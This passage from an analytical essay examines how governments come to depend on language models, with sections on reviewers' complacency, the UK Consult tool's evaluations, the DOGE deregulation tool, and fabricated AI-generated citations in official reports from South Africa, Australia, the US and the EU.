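This effect alone wouldn't lead to more missed errors as models improve. Suppose people miss 10% of targets when half of all bags contain one, and 40% when one bag in a hundred does. They miss five targets per 100 bags in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The total falls because there are 50 times fewer targets, while the miss rate is only four times higher.

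However, it does make checking less worthwhile. If a check found 60% of errors instead of 80%, the analyst's threshold for checking would rise from 2.5% to 3.3%, and she would no longer check even the model with a 3% error rate. An order to check everything would also achieve less than her office expected.

Reading a briefing is unlike scanning an X-ray, but the research on rare targets is still relevant when an analyst skims forty claims and decides which look doubtful. After months of sound drafts, she may skim faster and doubt fewer claims. The research is less relevant to the library search that follows, because searching for an invented study works equally well however rare such studies are.

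The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback, which also led to more false alarms. Rewards can help, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a target's rarity affected performance more than the reward for finding it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. This is a reason to doubt that planted errors would work as well in practice as in Yin and colleagues' mathematical model, where people respond only to incentives.

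### Service workers who skip the check

The analyst's own loss, *L*, depends largely on whether anyone will ask her to account for an error. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz studied this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 retail workers. Each participant imagined doing a service job with AI-generated material. Some read that they had to verify it thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the work.

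In one experiment, participants approved or rejected four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contradicted the instructions. One listed the shop as always open, although it had limited hours, and the other offered free shipping on every order, although there was a $50 minimum. Participants who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on a measure of complacency, which Le and Kunz define as knowingly neglecting to check. More complacent participants were more likely to approve the incorrect posts but no more likely to approve the correct ones.

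The retail workers showed the same pattern with a report containing made-up customer praise for a brand's colour options. Their years of experience made no significant difference.

Le and Kunz argue that workers neglect to check the AI's output mainly because they don't expect to have to justify how they checked it. Axios reported the main reason less precisely, as nobody paying attention to the errors. In the two experiments just described, accountability and the other factors in the analysis accounted for only 6% or 7% of the differences in complacency. The analysis also relied on how accountable people said they felt, so careful people may just have reported feeling more accountable.

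Workload also mattered in another experiment, where the AI made an error of omission by failing to mention a customer's missing charger in a refund request. Low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complex and participants also had several other urgent jobs. Policy staff often work under these conditions.

Another experiment compared people accountable for the results of their work with people accountable for following the correct procedure. Complacency caused fewer errors of commission in the first group. An office that audits whether staff have recorded their checks is holding them accountable for procedure, and staff may treat the completed form as proof that the work is sound.

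These findings support the part of the theory that concerns *L*, as does the earlier finding that people rejected more wrong answers when they received payment and feedback. But participants were responding to imaginary jobs, and Le and Kunz did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the findings can't show whether people check less as a model improves. Dell'Acqua varied accuracy, but his recruiters judged job applications with an algorithm's help. Neither study measured how many errors a better language model leaves in policy papers, so the reversal in the worked example remains a theoretical possibility.

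### When many offices share one error

So far the analyst has been working alone. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many organisations may buy the same AI system, so a weakness in it can cause failures in all of them at once. Suppose 50 offices each ask the same model for the same estimate, the model is wrong 2% of the time, and nobody checks. The average number of wrong papers is one, whether or not the offices' errors are related. What changes is how the errors are distributed:

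| | Unrelated errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one office is wrong | 64% | 2% |
| Chance that all 50 are wrong | Practically zero | 2% |
| Average number of wrong papers | 1 | 1 |

If every wrong paper does the same harm, the expected public loss is £1 million in both cases. A shared error is worse if the total harm grows faster than the number of wrong papers, as it might if 50 towns bought too few buses in the same year and competed for the same spare vehicles. It is also harder to discover, because no office has a different figure to raise doubts.

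Sharing may also weaken each analyst's reason to check. She can defend a mistake more easily if every other office made it. If that halved her loss to £5,000, her threshold would double to 5%, and she would stop checking a model that was wrong in 4% of documents. She might also assume that another office had already checked the figure. Le and Kunz found a similar effect within teams, where complacency did more to reduce people's willingness to check the AI's output when their work depended on that of colleagues.

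On the other hand, a single good check could correct all 50 papers. If the offices split the £200 cost, each would pay £4, and checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.05%. But somebody has to organise the check and pass on the result, and each office would save its £4 by leaving the check to the others.

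## How governments come to depend on language models

Many offices can share one model's error only if they have all built that model into their work. Governments usually reach this point in steps. An official tries a chatbot on her own, her department approves a tool, a team rebuilds a process around it, and managers set budgets and deadlines based on its speed. Eventually the people who could do or check the work without the tool may leave or lose practice. The early steps are well documented, and governments have published targets based on the tools' speed, but the loss of staff and skills is still mostly conjecture.

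### Private use

In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the opposite. The newspaper Aftonbladet mocked him in an editorial. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and warned that relying on AI for simple things could make people overconfident in it. Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

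Asking a chatbot for the opposite view is fairly safe. Asking what other countries have done is riskier, because the model may misreport a foreign policy and a prime minister has little time to check. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's answer changed a Swedish decision, but an outsider would struggle to find out because private use often leaves no record in the official file. Dignum's warning that small uses lead to larger ones is plausible, but one politician's habits can't confirm it.

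### An approved tool

Departments can bring private use into the open by giving officials an approved tool. The UK's Redbox, for example, summarised long documents and drafted briefing notes. At its peak, 5,330 officials used it, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government then stopped developing it because technology companies had begun to offer similar tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, inside software officials already used.

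At this stage, a department can still replace one tool with another fairly easily, but it may find it harder to go without one. When a language model comes with an existing software deal, nobody has to decide separately to adopt it, and officials see it whenever they open a document.

The same announcement cites a trial suggesting that Copilot could save officials two weeks a year, based on their own estimates of the time they saved. The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of Copilot, published in 2025, found no robust evidence that such savings had made the department more productive. In observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than people without it, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The Central Bank of Ireland's trial also found better results on documents and worse results on data.

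An official's estimate of the time a language model saves her may also leave out the time someone else spends checking her work. A department that uses such estimates to plan its staffing could end up with too few people to do the checks.

### A process built around the tool

Redbox and Copilot help with tasks that officials could still do in the old way, but Consult, a tool for analysing public consultations, changes the process itself. When a government asks the public about a proposal, many people reply in their own words. Analysts traditionally read some of the replies, agree on a list of themes, and then record which themes every reply mentions. Departments often hire consultants for this, at a cost of up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult. Consult uses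 a language model for both stages. The model proposes themes, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns the themes to individual replies.

The government's best-known example is the Independent Water Commission's review of water regulation in England and Wales. The Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government said the tool helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

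Twenty-two hours works out to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. Officials in an earlier exercise took a median of 23 seconds to check the themes for each response. At that pace, the experts could have checked about 3,400 responses in 22 hours. The Independent Water Commission (2025) confirms that the evaluation compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample.

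But the Commission relied on Consult less than one might assume from the headline figure. Of the 50,114 responses it received, 48,345 came through four organised campaigns, including 970 that followed a single template. Policy experts separately analysed each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups, while Consult helped with the many short answers.

Those short answers could still affect how officials described public opinion. One question asked respondents what they most wanted from the water system, and 361 people who chose "other" explained their choice. The Commission reported that the most common themes in these answers were nationalisation (19%), safe and clean water (16%), climate resilience (11%), holistic water management (10%) and regulation (9%). The last three are so close that a few mistaken labels could change their order.

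### How the government tested Consult

The government announced that Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, because it had two chances to find a match and each group had only one. If a third group of people had taken part, and each pair of groups had agreed 55% of the time, the third group could have matched at least one of the others up to 77.5% of the time. It would have reached that figure if all three groups agreed on 32.5% of the replies and exactly two agreed on each of the rest. Consult still did better than this, but by less than 6 percentage points rather than almost 28.

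A fairer measure is the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a reply about free buses mentions cost and rural areas, but the tool records only cost. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 score is 0.67. In the water exercise, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

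These scores also depend on whether the reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their own. In the first live test, on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures, six officials saw each reply alongside the themes Consult had chosen and changed any themes they disagreed with. They made no changes for 60% of the replies, and the tool scored 0.76, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). But in this set-up, a mistake that a reviewer overlooks raises the tool's score. If the tool mislabels 20 replies out of 100 and the reviewer corrects only 12, the evaluation will count 88 as right instead of 80.

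A larger evaluation used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 replies. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that Consult's answers matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' answers matched each other. Reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged, while two reviewers gave identical answers 65% of the time.

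This doesn't show that Consult was more accurate than the reviewers, because both reviewers started from its answers. Suppose one reviewer changes 20 answers out of 100 and another changes a different 20. Each agrees with the tool on 80 answers, but they agree with each other on only 60. The tool would look more consistent than the reviewers even if all 40 corrections were right. The two percentages also come from different phases of the evaluation, and experts gave further feedback on the list of themes between the two phases.

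The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a similar tool and reports both kinds of test:

| Tool and consultation | Did reviewers see the tool's answer first? | F1, tool and person | F1, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, water | Not stated in the announcement | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
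| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, test data | No | 0.75 | Not reported as F1 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Not reported as F1 |

The transport tool scored much higher when people edited its answers than when they worked independently. Automation bias would produce such a difference, but the two tests used different questions, so some of the difference may have other causes. On some questions, the department also measured how well people agreed with each other, and the tool generally agreed with them at least as well.

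Consult did less well in an early test, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025 in its official record of the tool. Consult then used GPT-4o. Two policy advisers each assigned themes to 600 replies, as did a senior adviser, whose answers counted as correct. Consult matched the senior adviser 62% of the time, while the two advisers did so 70% to 73% of the time. The test was small and the Incubator for AI has since changed Consult, so the result is weak evidence about the current version.

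The teams that built these tools also ran the evaluations and published unusually detailed results, including unflattering ones. For example, when the Incubator for AI tested Consult on replies from a campaign about disability benefits, it first scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a later round with a single reviewer, it scored 0.86. The evaluation doesn't show how much of the increase came from a better tool or list of themes and how much from a more lenient reviewer.

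### Themes that go missing or change places

Officials need to know which concerns were most common, but they seldom need to know exactly how many people raised each one. Makinson and colleagues describe Consult's rankings as near-identical to the reviewers'. The positions of themes in the two rankings differed by about one place on average, although on four of the six questions a theme differed by four or five places.

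Even a small change in the ranking of themes can matter. In Makinson and colleagues' example question, Consult counted one theme 318 times and another 277 times. After reviewers corrected its work, the counts were 250 and 329. The corrections would have changed the answer given to a minister who asked which theme respondents mentioned most.

Consult was also poor at detecting themes missing from its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times in the Scottish exercise, while reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or recorded general opposition. Reviewers later decided that most of the missing themes had appeared on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it for them to edit.

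They concluded that they should have trusted the AI's original themes more, and advised other departments to make fewer changes. The lesson may also be that officials should keep the longer list. Either way, the choice of themes matters more than any later step, because the model can't assign a theme that isn't on the list.

The Department for Transport measured such omissions more directly. Without human help, its tool found 124 of the 165 themes that researchers had identified, or about 75%. Half of the tool's own themes had no match on the researchers' lists, but some of these may have been real concerns that the researchers had missed. A language model matched the themes, which adds some uncertainty to both figures.

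### The case for using these tools

Human analysts also make mistakes. In the early test of Consult, the two advisers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 replies, such as skipping a reply or putting a label in the wrong place. The tool made no such errors. It processed the sample in 3 minutes, while people took 6 hours and cost about 400 times as much.

People also disagree about what a reply means. If two careful reviewers assign different themes to a third or more of the replies, no tool can match both reviewers on those replies. Officials in the Scottish exercise thought Consult reduced bias because its themes came from the replies instead of from their own expectations.

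These tools can also help governments process more of the evidence. Analysts sometimes read only a sample of the replies to a large consultation, whereas the transport tool processes every reply. A person whose letter would have been left out of the sample may therefore have some influence on the result, even if no official reads it. The department estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

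Officials in the Scottish exercise reported that the tool left them more time to consider what the responses meant for policy. This could help the ministry considering free buses. Its analysts might otherwise spend three months counting how many people mentioned fares, then have a week to work out what to do about villages without a bus service.

### From checking everything to checking a sample

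A process built around a tool becomes riskier as people remove the checks. In the Scottish exercise, officials checked the themes for every reply, but they wanted to check fewer. One told the researchers that "it would be great not to have to do 100% checking". The officials still wanted some human checks before they would trust the results.

The Department for Transport has already made it optional to check which themes the tool assigns to each reply. Officials must still read a random sample of replies and review the list of themes, which took them 160 minutes per 100 replies on average. The department argues that this is the best use of their time. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the share who mention a theme is a poor measure of public opinion. The department's guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view" over exact percentages.

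This argument is good if the errors are random, because a few wrong labels in each direction will barely affect the overall picture. It is weaker if the tool repeatedly gets one theme wrong. On the Scottish question where the top two themes changed places, one theme accounted for more than half of the labels that reviewers removed. An office that never checked the labels could miss such an error, no matter how many replies it collected.

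Checking has not declined everywhere. The Department for Work and Pensions used 125 reviewers to decide whether Consult was good enough for its full set of responses, and tested the tool again after the consultation closed. The documents show that there is demand for less checking and that one department now requires less, but not that officials have generally stopped checking.

### Targets that assume the tool's speed

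The UK government expects Consult to save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, which it values at £20 million. At 220 working days a year, that is the work of about 340 full-time staff. The government presents the saving as time for other work, not as a plan to cut jobs. It had already published the 75,000-day figure in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, when Consult was still in trial.

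Actual use is much more limited so far. In September 2026, the Incubator for AI was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and accepting no new ones, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027. Most departments can't use the tool yet, so government as a whole can't depend on it.

The targets could create dependence later. DSIT hopes that cheaper analysis will allow departments to run more consultations. If departments do so, and set timetables that allow two hours for sorting responses, they would find it very hard to return to manual work. At one minute per response, 50,000 responses would take a person more than 800 hours. An official who discovered a serious fault in the tool a week before the deadline would have to delay the policy or publish results she didn't trust. This is conjecture, since none of these documents describes such a case.

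### The American deregulation tool

In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative of the Trump administration, planned to use AI on decisions with far more direct consequences. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025), its "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" was meant to review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those the law no longer required. A presentation dated 1 July 2025 estimated that about 100,000 could be eliminated. The goal was to eliminate half of all federal regulatory mandates by January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration.

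Under the plan in the presentation, the automated tool would do most of the work, "with some staff feedback", according to WJBC, an American radio station citing the Post's report. Agencies had until September to complete their lists of rules to eliminate, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*.

To remove 100,000 rules between 1 July and the anniversary, agencies would have had to deal with more than 3,400 a week. If a lawyer spent an hour on each rule, the work would take 100,000 hours. Staff could meet such a deadline only by accepting most of the tool's answers quickly or by hiring many lawyers.

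The target also gave agencies a reason to accept the tool's mistake when it listed a rule that the law still required, since repealing that rule would look like progress, whereas keeping an obsolete rule by mistake would move the agency further from its goal. If only 1% of the 100,000 rules on the list were there by mistake, agencies would repeal 1,000 required rules unless somebody examined the whole list to find them.

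The tool was also asked only whether a statute requires a rule, not whether the rule is worth keeping. A rule that no statute requires can still prevent accidents or protect savings, so an official who treats even a correct answer as a recommendation to repeal would overlook the rule's possible benefits.

Agencies had begun to use the tool. Employees at the Department of Housing and Urban Development told the Post that AI had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations there, and one said that it had made several errors and sometimes misunderstood the law. A White House spokesman told the newspaper that no single plan had been approved.

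The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025) and the other reports all rely on the Post's account, so they don't confirm it independently. They are evidence of an ambitious plan and some early use, but they don't show that agencies repealed 100,000 rules. The tool has made the repeal process faster, but the formal procedure that US agencies generally have to follow can still slow it. So can the courts, which have begun to rule on how agencies use AI.

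### Losing the people who can check

A department that stops doing a task by hand for long enough may no longer have anyone who can do it well. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% after several months with it.

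The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to the system's help. But the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed. The system's task, marking suspicious areas on a video image, is also very different from drafting a policy paper. The study makes loss of skill a reasonable concern for government, but it can't be used to estimate how large the loss would be or how quickly it would happen.

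Policy analysts who stop reading replies themselves could lose knowledge of the subject as well as speed at sorting. A junior official who reads 2,000 letters about bus travel may learn that young people in villages need evening services more than cheaper tickets, even if nobody asked about timetables. If she sees only a dashboard of themes, she may never learn enough about the subject to notice what the dashboard leaves out. Researchers have not measured whether this happens.

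Governments also need people with these skills to test the tools. Every evaluation of Consult relied on officials who could read a reply and decide for themselves what it meant. Of the 15 officials who gave the Department for Transport feedback on its tool, two thirds had experience of this kind of analysis, which they could have gained before the tool existed. If their successors learn only by editing a model's answers, future tests may measure little more than how closely those officials have learned to agree with the model.

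The tools won't necessarily reduce the government's expertise, however. If a department used to pay consultants to read the responses, its own officials may have had little practice at it. They could get more practice by using a tool that has them choose the themes and read a sample. The Department for Transport trained its officials in how social researchers normally analyse such responses, and the officials found the training useful.

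The 2025 essay *Slopworld 2035*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, imagines an extreme loss of experts. In its scenario, companies exaggerate what unreliable AI systems can do, and employers who want to cut costs use them to replace skilled people. The systems can replace experts without being better than them, as long as buyers believe they are better or care more about the savings. Titotal considers the story unlikely, and models have since become more capable than some of it assumes.

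The argument depends on buyers being unable to see the loss of quality. In policy work, the savings appear in this year's budget, but it may take years to discover that a forecast was wrong. By then the experts may have retired or found other jobs, and replacing people with twenty years of experience takes longer than cancelling a software licence. A government that regrets the change could therefore be unable to reverse it quickly.

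Some evidence supports parts of this story. The UK government publicised the comparison between 83% and 55%, which made Consult look better than the F1 scores did. DOGE planned to remove half of all federal rules with little human review. But the UK government also tested Consult on live consultations, published its weaknesses and postponed the wider roll-out. Outsiders have also found fabricated references in official documents, so bad work is sometimes noticed.

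Better models make the outcome the essay describes less likely, because a system that does the work well is not slop, but a department could still come to depend on a model it can no longer check. An accurate model gives managers a stronger reason to let the experts go and leaves the remaining staff with fewer mistakes to learn from. When the model gets an unusual question wrong, such as how free travel would affect a region that has just lost its main employer, the department may have nobody left who can recognize the error.

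## Fabricated evidence in official documents

The errors outsiders have exposed in official documents so far took little expertise to recognise. Most were fabricated citations, meaning references to works that do not exist, sometimes attributed to real authors and journals. Governments, their consultants and a European Union agency have all published such citations since 2025. Some have confirmed that AI was the cause. In other cases, AI use is inferred from the kind of mistake or from traces in the text.

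### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's draft National AI Policy proposed several new watchdogs, including a dedicated commission, and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April.

At least six of the document's 67 references were to articles that do not exist, and TechCentral reports that several of the supposed authors had never written on the topics in question.

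The government inferred that AI was responsible. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said "the most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). A few days later, his department's director-general blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" outright, though the department was still investigating (Moyo, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, 2026).

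The civil rights group Article One pointed out the six references in a letter. The letter prompted the news outlet News24 to investigate, according to iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe*. News24 published its findings two weeks after the draft came out.

Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April, and the department suspended two officials. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June, two days after the deadline for public comments, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). In September, Malatsi promised a new draft by March 2027, as Schutters reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026). The false references have therefore delayed the policy by almost a year.

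Within days of the withdrawal, News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in the Department of Home Affairs' white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which Cabinet had approved on 3 April. The department suspended two officials and withdrew the reference list, but kept the white paper. iAfrica's *Two South African Home Affairs Officials Suspended After AI Hallucinations Found* reports that the department also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

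### Deloitte's welfare review in Australia

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. The department wanted to know whether the IT system behind the framework was working as intended. Deloitte charged A$440,000 and dated its final report 4 July 2025.

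The report cited two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them in six footnotes. It also cited a nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. It quoted a federal judge on who must prove that a welfare debt is owed, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that contains neither paragraph. When staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked the references one by one, they found others they could not trace. According to documents the department later released, they also noted that the report cited nonexistent sections of a social security act.

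Deloitte confirmed in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance has published, that its team had used AI. At the end of the review, the team gave AI tools its list of sources and draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. The team also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case. The tools were ChatGPT and an in-house system based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

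Even in a seemingly clerical task like completing citations, a language model may invent a missing title or page number. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. The team's training had covered the need to check such output against the sources.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, says he alerted the media to the errors, according to Fortune (2025). The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. That afternoon, Deloitte drafted a press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Deloitte confirmed to the Department of Finance 11 days later that it had used AI. The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors.

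The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, in a letter it has released. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, according to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites evidence the Department of Finance gave to a Senate hearing. This was about 22% of the price. iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, but Fortune gives $290,000 as the price of the whole report, evidently in US dollars.

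Deloitte's chief executive apologised in October 2025 and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had already published a corrected version of the report, which it also had to replace on 3 February 2026 (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

### Canada, the United States and the European Union

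Deloitte also wrote a 526-page report on health care for the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. iAfrica gives the price as $1.2 million without specifying the currency. The report contained fake citations, which iAfrica attributes to generative AI, citing a November 2025 story in The Independent. This second-hand evidence is much weaker than the letter in the Australian case. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report.

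In May 2025, the Trump administration published the "Make America Healthy Again" report, a broad assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Several of the studies cited in its 522 footnotes did not exist, and at least 21 links were dead, according to a Washington Post review described by HealthDay (2026). Other references gave the wrong authors or journals.

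The Post also found that some of the web addresses contained a marker that people often treat as a sign of ChatGPT. The marker is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find or handle those links, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the missing studies or wrote any of the text. Journalists reported the errors the same month the report came out. The White House press secretary called them "formatting issues", and the administration published a revised version within hours.

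The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) publishes reports on threats to computer systems in Europe. Der Spiegel reported that researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the agency's 2025 reports were incorrect. The agency admitted that two of its reports contained sources invented by AI, according to iAfrica.

### The cases side by side

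| Document | What was false | Evidence of AI use | Who reported it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, AI policy | At least 6 of 67 references | Minister's inference; department later blamed AI tools | Article One and News24, within two weeks | Policy withdrawn; new draft promised by March 2027 |
| South Africa, immigration white paper | More than 100 references | Suspected by the department | News24, within a month of Cabinet approval | Reference list withdrawn, paper kept |
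| Australia, welfare review | Several works and a court quotation | Confirmed by Deloitte | An academic and the Australian Financial Review, after seven weeks | A$97,587 repaid; report corrected twice |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, health report | An unspecified number of citations | Reported by the press | The Independent, in November 2025 | Report corrected |
| United States, children's health report | Several studies; 21 or more of the links were dead | Inferred from a marker in web addresses | Journalists, in the same month | Report revised within hours |
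| EU, cyber threat report | 26 of 492 footnotes | Admitted by the agency | German researchers | Errors admitted |

The counts are not directly comparable. At least six works on the South African list, or 9%, do not exist. The European figure of about 5% covers incorrect footnotes, which may include real works cited with the wrong details. A dead link may once have led to a real page, so it does not prove that a source was fabricated.

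An incorrect footnote is not in itself evidence of AI use. The Australian department's staff found a Senate report credited to the wrong committee and an ombudsman's report with the wrong number, mistakes that people also make. A citation to a nonexistent book by a real scholar is much harder to explain as a careless mistake.

### Why nobody inside noticed

In every case in the table, outsiders brought the false references to public attention after the institution's own reviewers had missed them. The South African policy had passed through a department, a minister's office and Cabinet. Schutters reports that Malatsi described his side's feedback on the first draft as "very, very robust". But Malatsi also admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026, *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*). His reviewers evidently concentrated on what the policy proposed and assumed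 that the references were sound.

Three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, an official at Australia's employment department sent it a list of "formatting issues", including broken links in 11 footnotes. The references to Crawford's non-existent books had no links, so checking links could not expose them. The official also treated the broken links as a formatting problem, when they could have been a reason to ask whether the sources existed.

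A small random check would probably have caught at least one of the South African errors. If six of 67 references are false, a reviewer who looks up ten has a 64% chance of finding a false one. If she looks up 20, the chance is 89%, and at five minutes each this takes less than two hours. For the European report, with 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492, she would need to check about 40 for a 90% chance, which would take a little over three hours.

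One false reference would then justify checking the rest. Checking all 67 South African references at the same pace would take less than six hours, compared with a delay of almost a year. The time needed is therefore a poor explanation for the failure. More likely, nobody had the job of looking up the references, and each reviewer assumed someone else had done it.

### The cases nobody finds

Invented references are among the easiest errors to find, so they will be over-represented among known cases. Suppose 100 official documents contain an invented study and another 100 contain an unsuitable assumption, like the one behind the 30% rise in bus journeys. If outsiders discover 30 of the invented studies and only one of the assumptions, the press will report 30 times as many invented studies as unsuitable assumptions, although both are equally common. The known cases are therefore very weak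 evidence of how often models introduce subtler errors into policy work, or how often those errors go uncorrected.

All the documents in the table were also public and listed their sources, so outsiders could check them. Outsiders cannot read a confidential briefing or look up the sources of a published paper that has no footnotes. An office could avoid this kind of scandal just by citing less, which would make its other mistakes harder to find.

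Critics also have more reason to check some documents than others. A government's AI policy, a review of welfare penalties and a health report led by Kennedy all attract people looking for faults. Lawsuits do too. In one, a US judge found that new rules for teen pregnancy prevention grants cited studies that appeared not to exist. A report on drainage standards may contain just as many invented references but never be read by a critic.

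The second South African case suggests that detection depends heavily on who is checking. It involved more than 100 fabricated references, compared with six in the AI policy, but they became public only after the policy had made the subject news. If News24 had not already been checking references, they might still be there.

Estimating how common the problem is requires examining documents whether or not they look suspicious. The Home Affairs review could do this for one department, because it covers every policy document since ChatGPT's release. If the department publishes the results, they will include documents without false references, which newspapers would not report on.

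### Whether the conclusions survive

Several of these institutions argued that the false references did not affect the substance of the documents. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations, and a spokesman for the employment department said that "the substance of the independent review is retained", according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Home Affairs said that its white paper was "not materially affected". Malatsi, however, said that the failure in his own department's draft was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the policy's credibility.

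The defence works only if the analyst reached her recommendation before she looked for the evidence. The invented evaluation by Harlow and Pine supposedly found that free bus travel raised youth employment by 4%. If the analyst used that figure to calculate how many jobs the scheme would create, her estimate has lost its basis. If she had already made the estimate from other data and then asked a model for a supporting reference, deleting the reference doesn't change how well supported the estimate is.

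In the second situation, though, making this defence also means admitting that the document led readers to believe research supported the estimate when its author had never used that research.

The Home Affairs white paper seems to fit this description. The department's initial review suggested that somebody had generated the references after the text was finished, and the text does not cite them. The paper may therefore describe the government's position accurately, as the department maintained, but that would not show that the position is sound. The reference list made the paper look better researched than it was, and even with the list removed, it is unclear what research, if any, informed the paper.

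The Australian report is more complicated because its findings rest on several kinds of evidence. The invented books do not affect the footnotes that cite interviews and internal documents. Deloitte could not assure the government that the system complied with the law. This is the most important doubt about the system, and it has support from outside the report. According to the Greens, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of more than 1,000 people.

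The defence is weaker for the report's legal arguments. A review of whether a system complies with the law needs to state the law correctly, but the quotation this one attributed to a judge does not appear in the order it cited. Deloitte later revised its summary of the case.

Deloitte's proposed replacements for the non-existent works also suggest that some of the claims came before the sources. Six footnotes had cited different pages of one of the non-existent books attributed to Crawford, and Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same real chapter, which she had co-written. It also proposed replacing Adams's supposed article on choice and responsibility in social security with her article on the structure of the Australian privacy and information regulator. If a source on such a different subject can support the same sentence, the sentence probably did not depend on the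 original source.

The AI tools may have garbled the details of some works that the team had actually read, since Deloitte said it had given them a complete list of sources. This is plausible for Carney's article, because the real one appeared in the same issue of the same journal. Even if the title is corrected, someone has to read the article to check whether it supports the report's claim. The journalist said in the enquiry that the report had used Carney's work to justify a modular design for the system, although the article argued against "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" because a modular system could be more responsive to individual cases.

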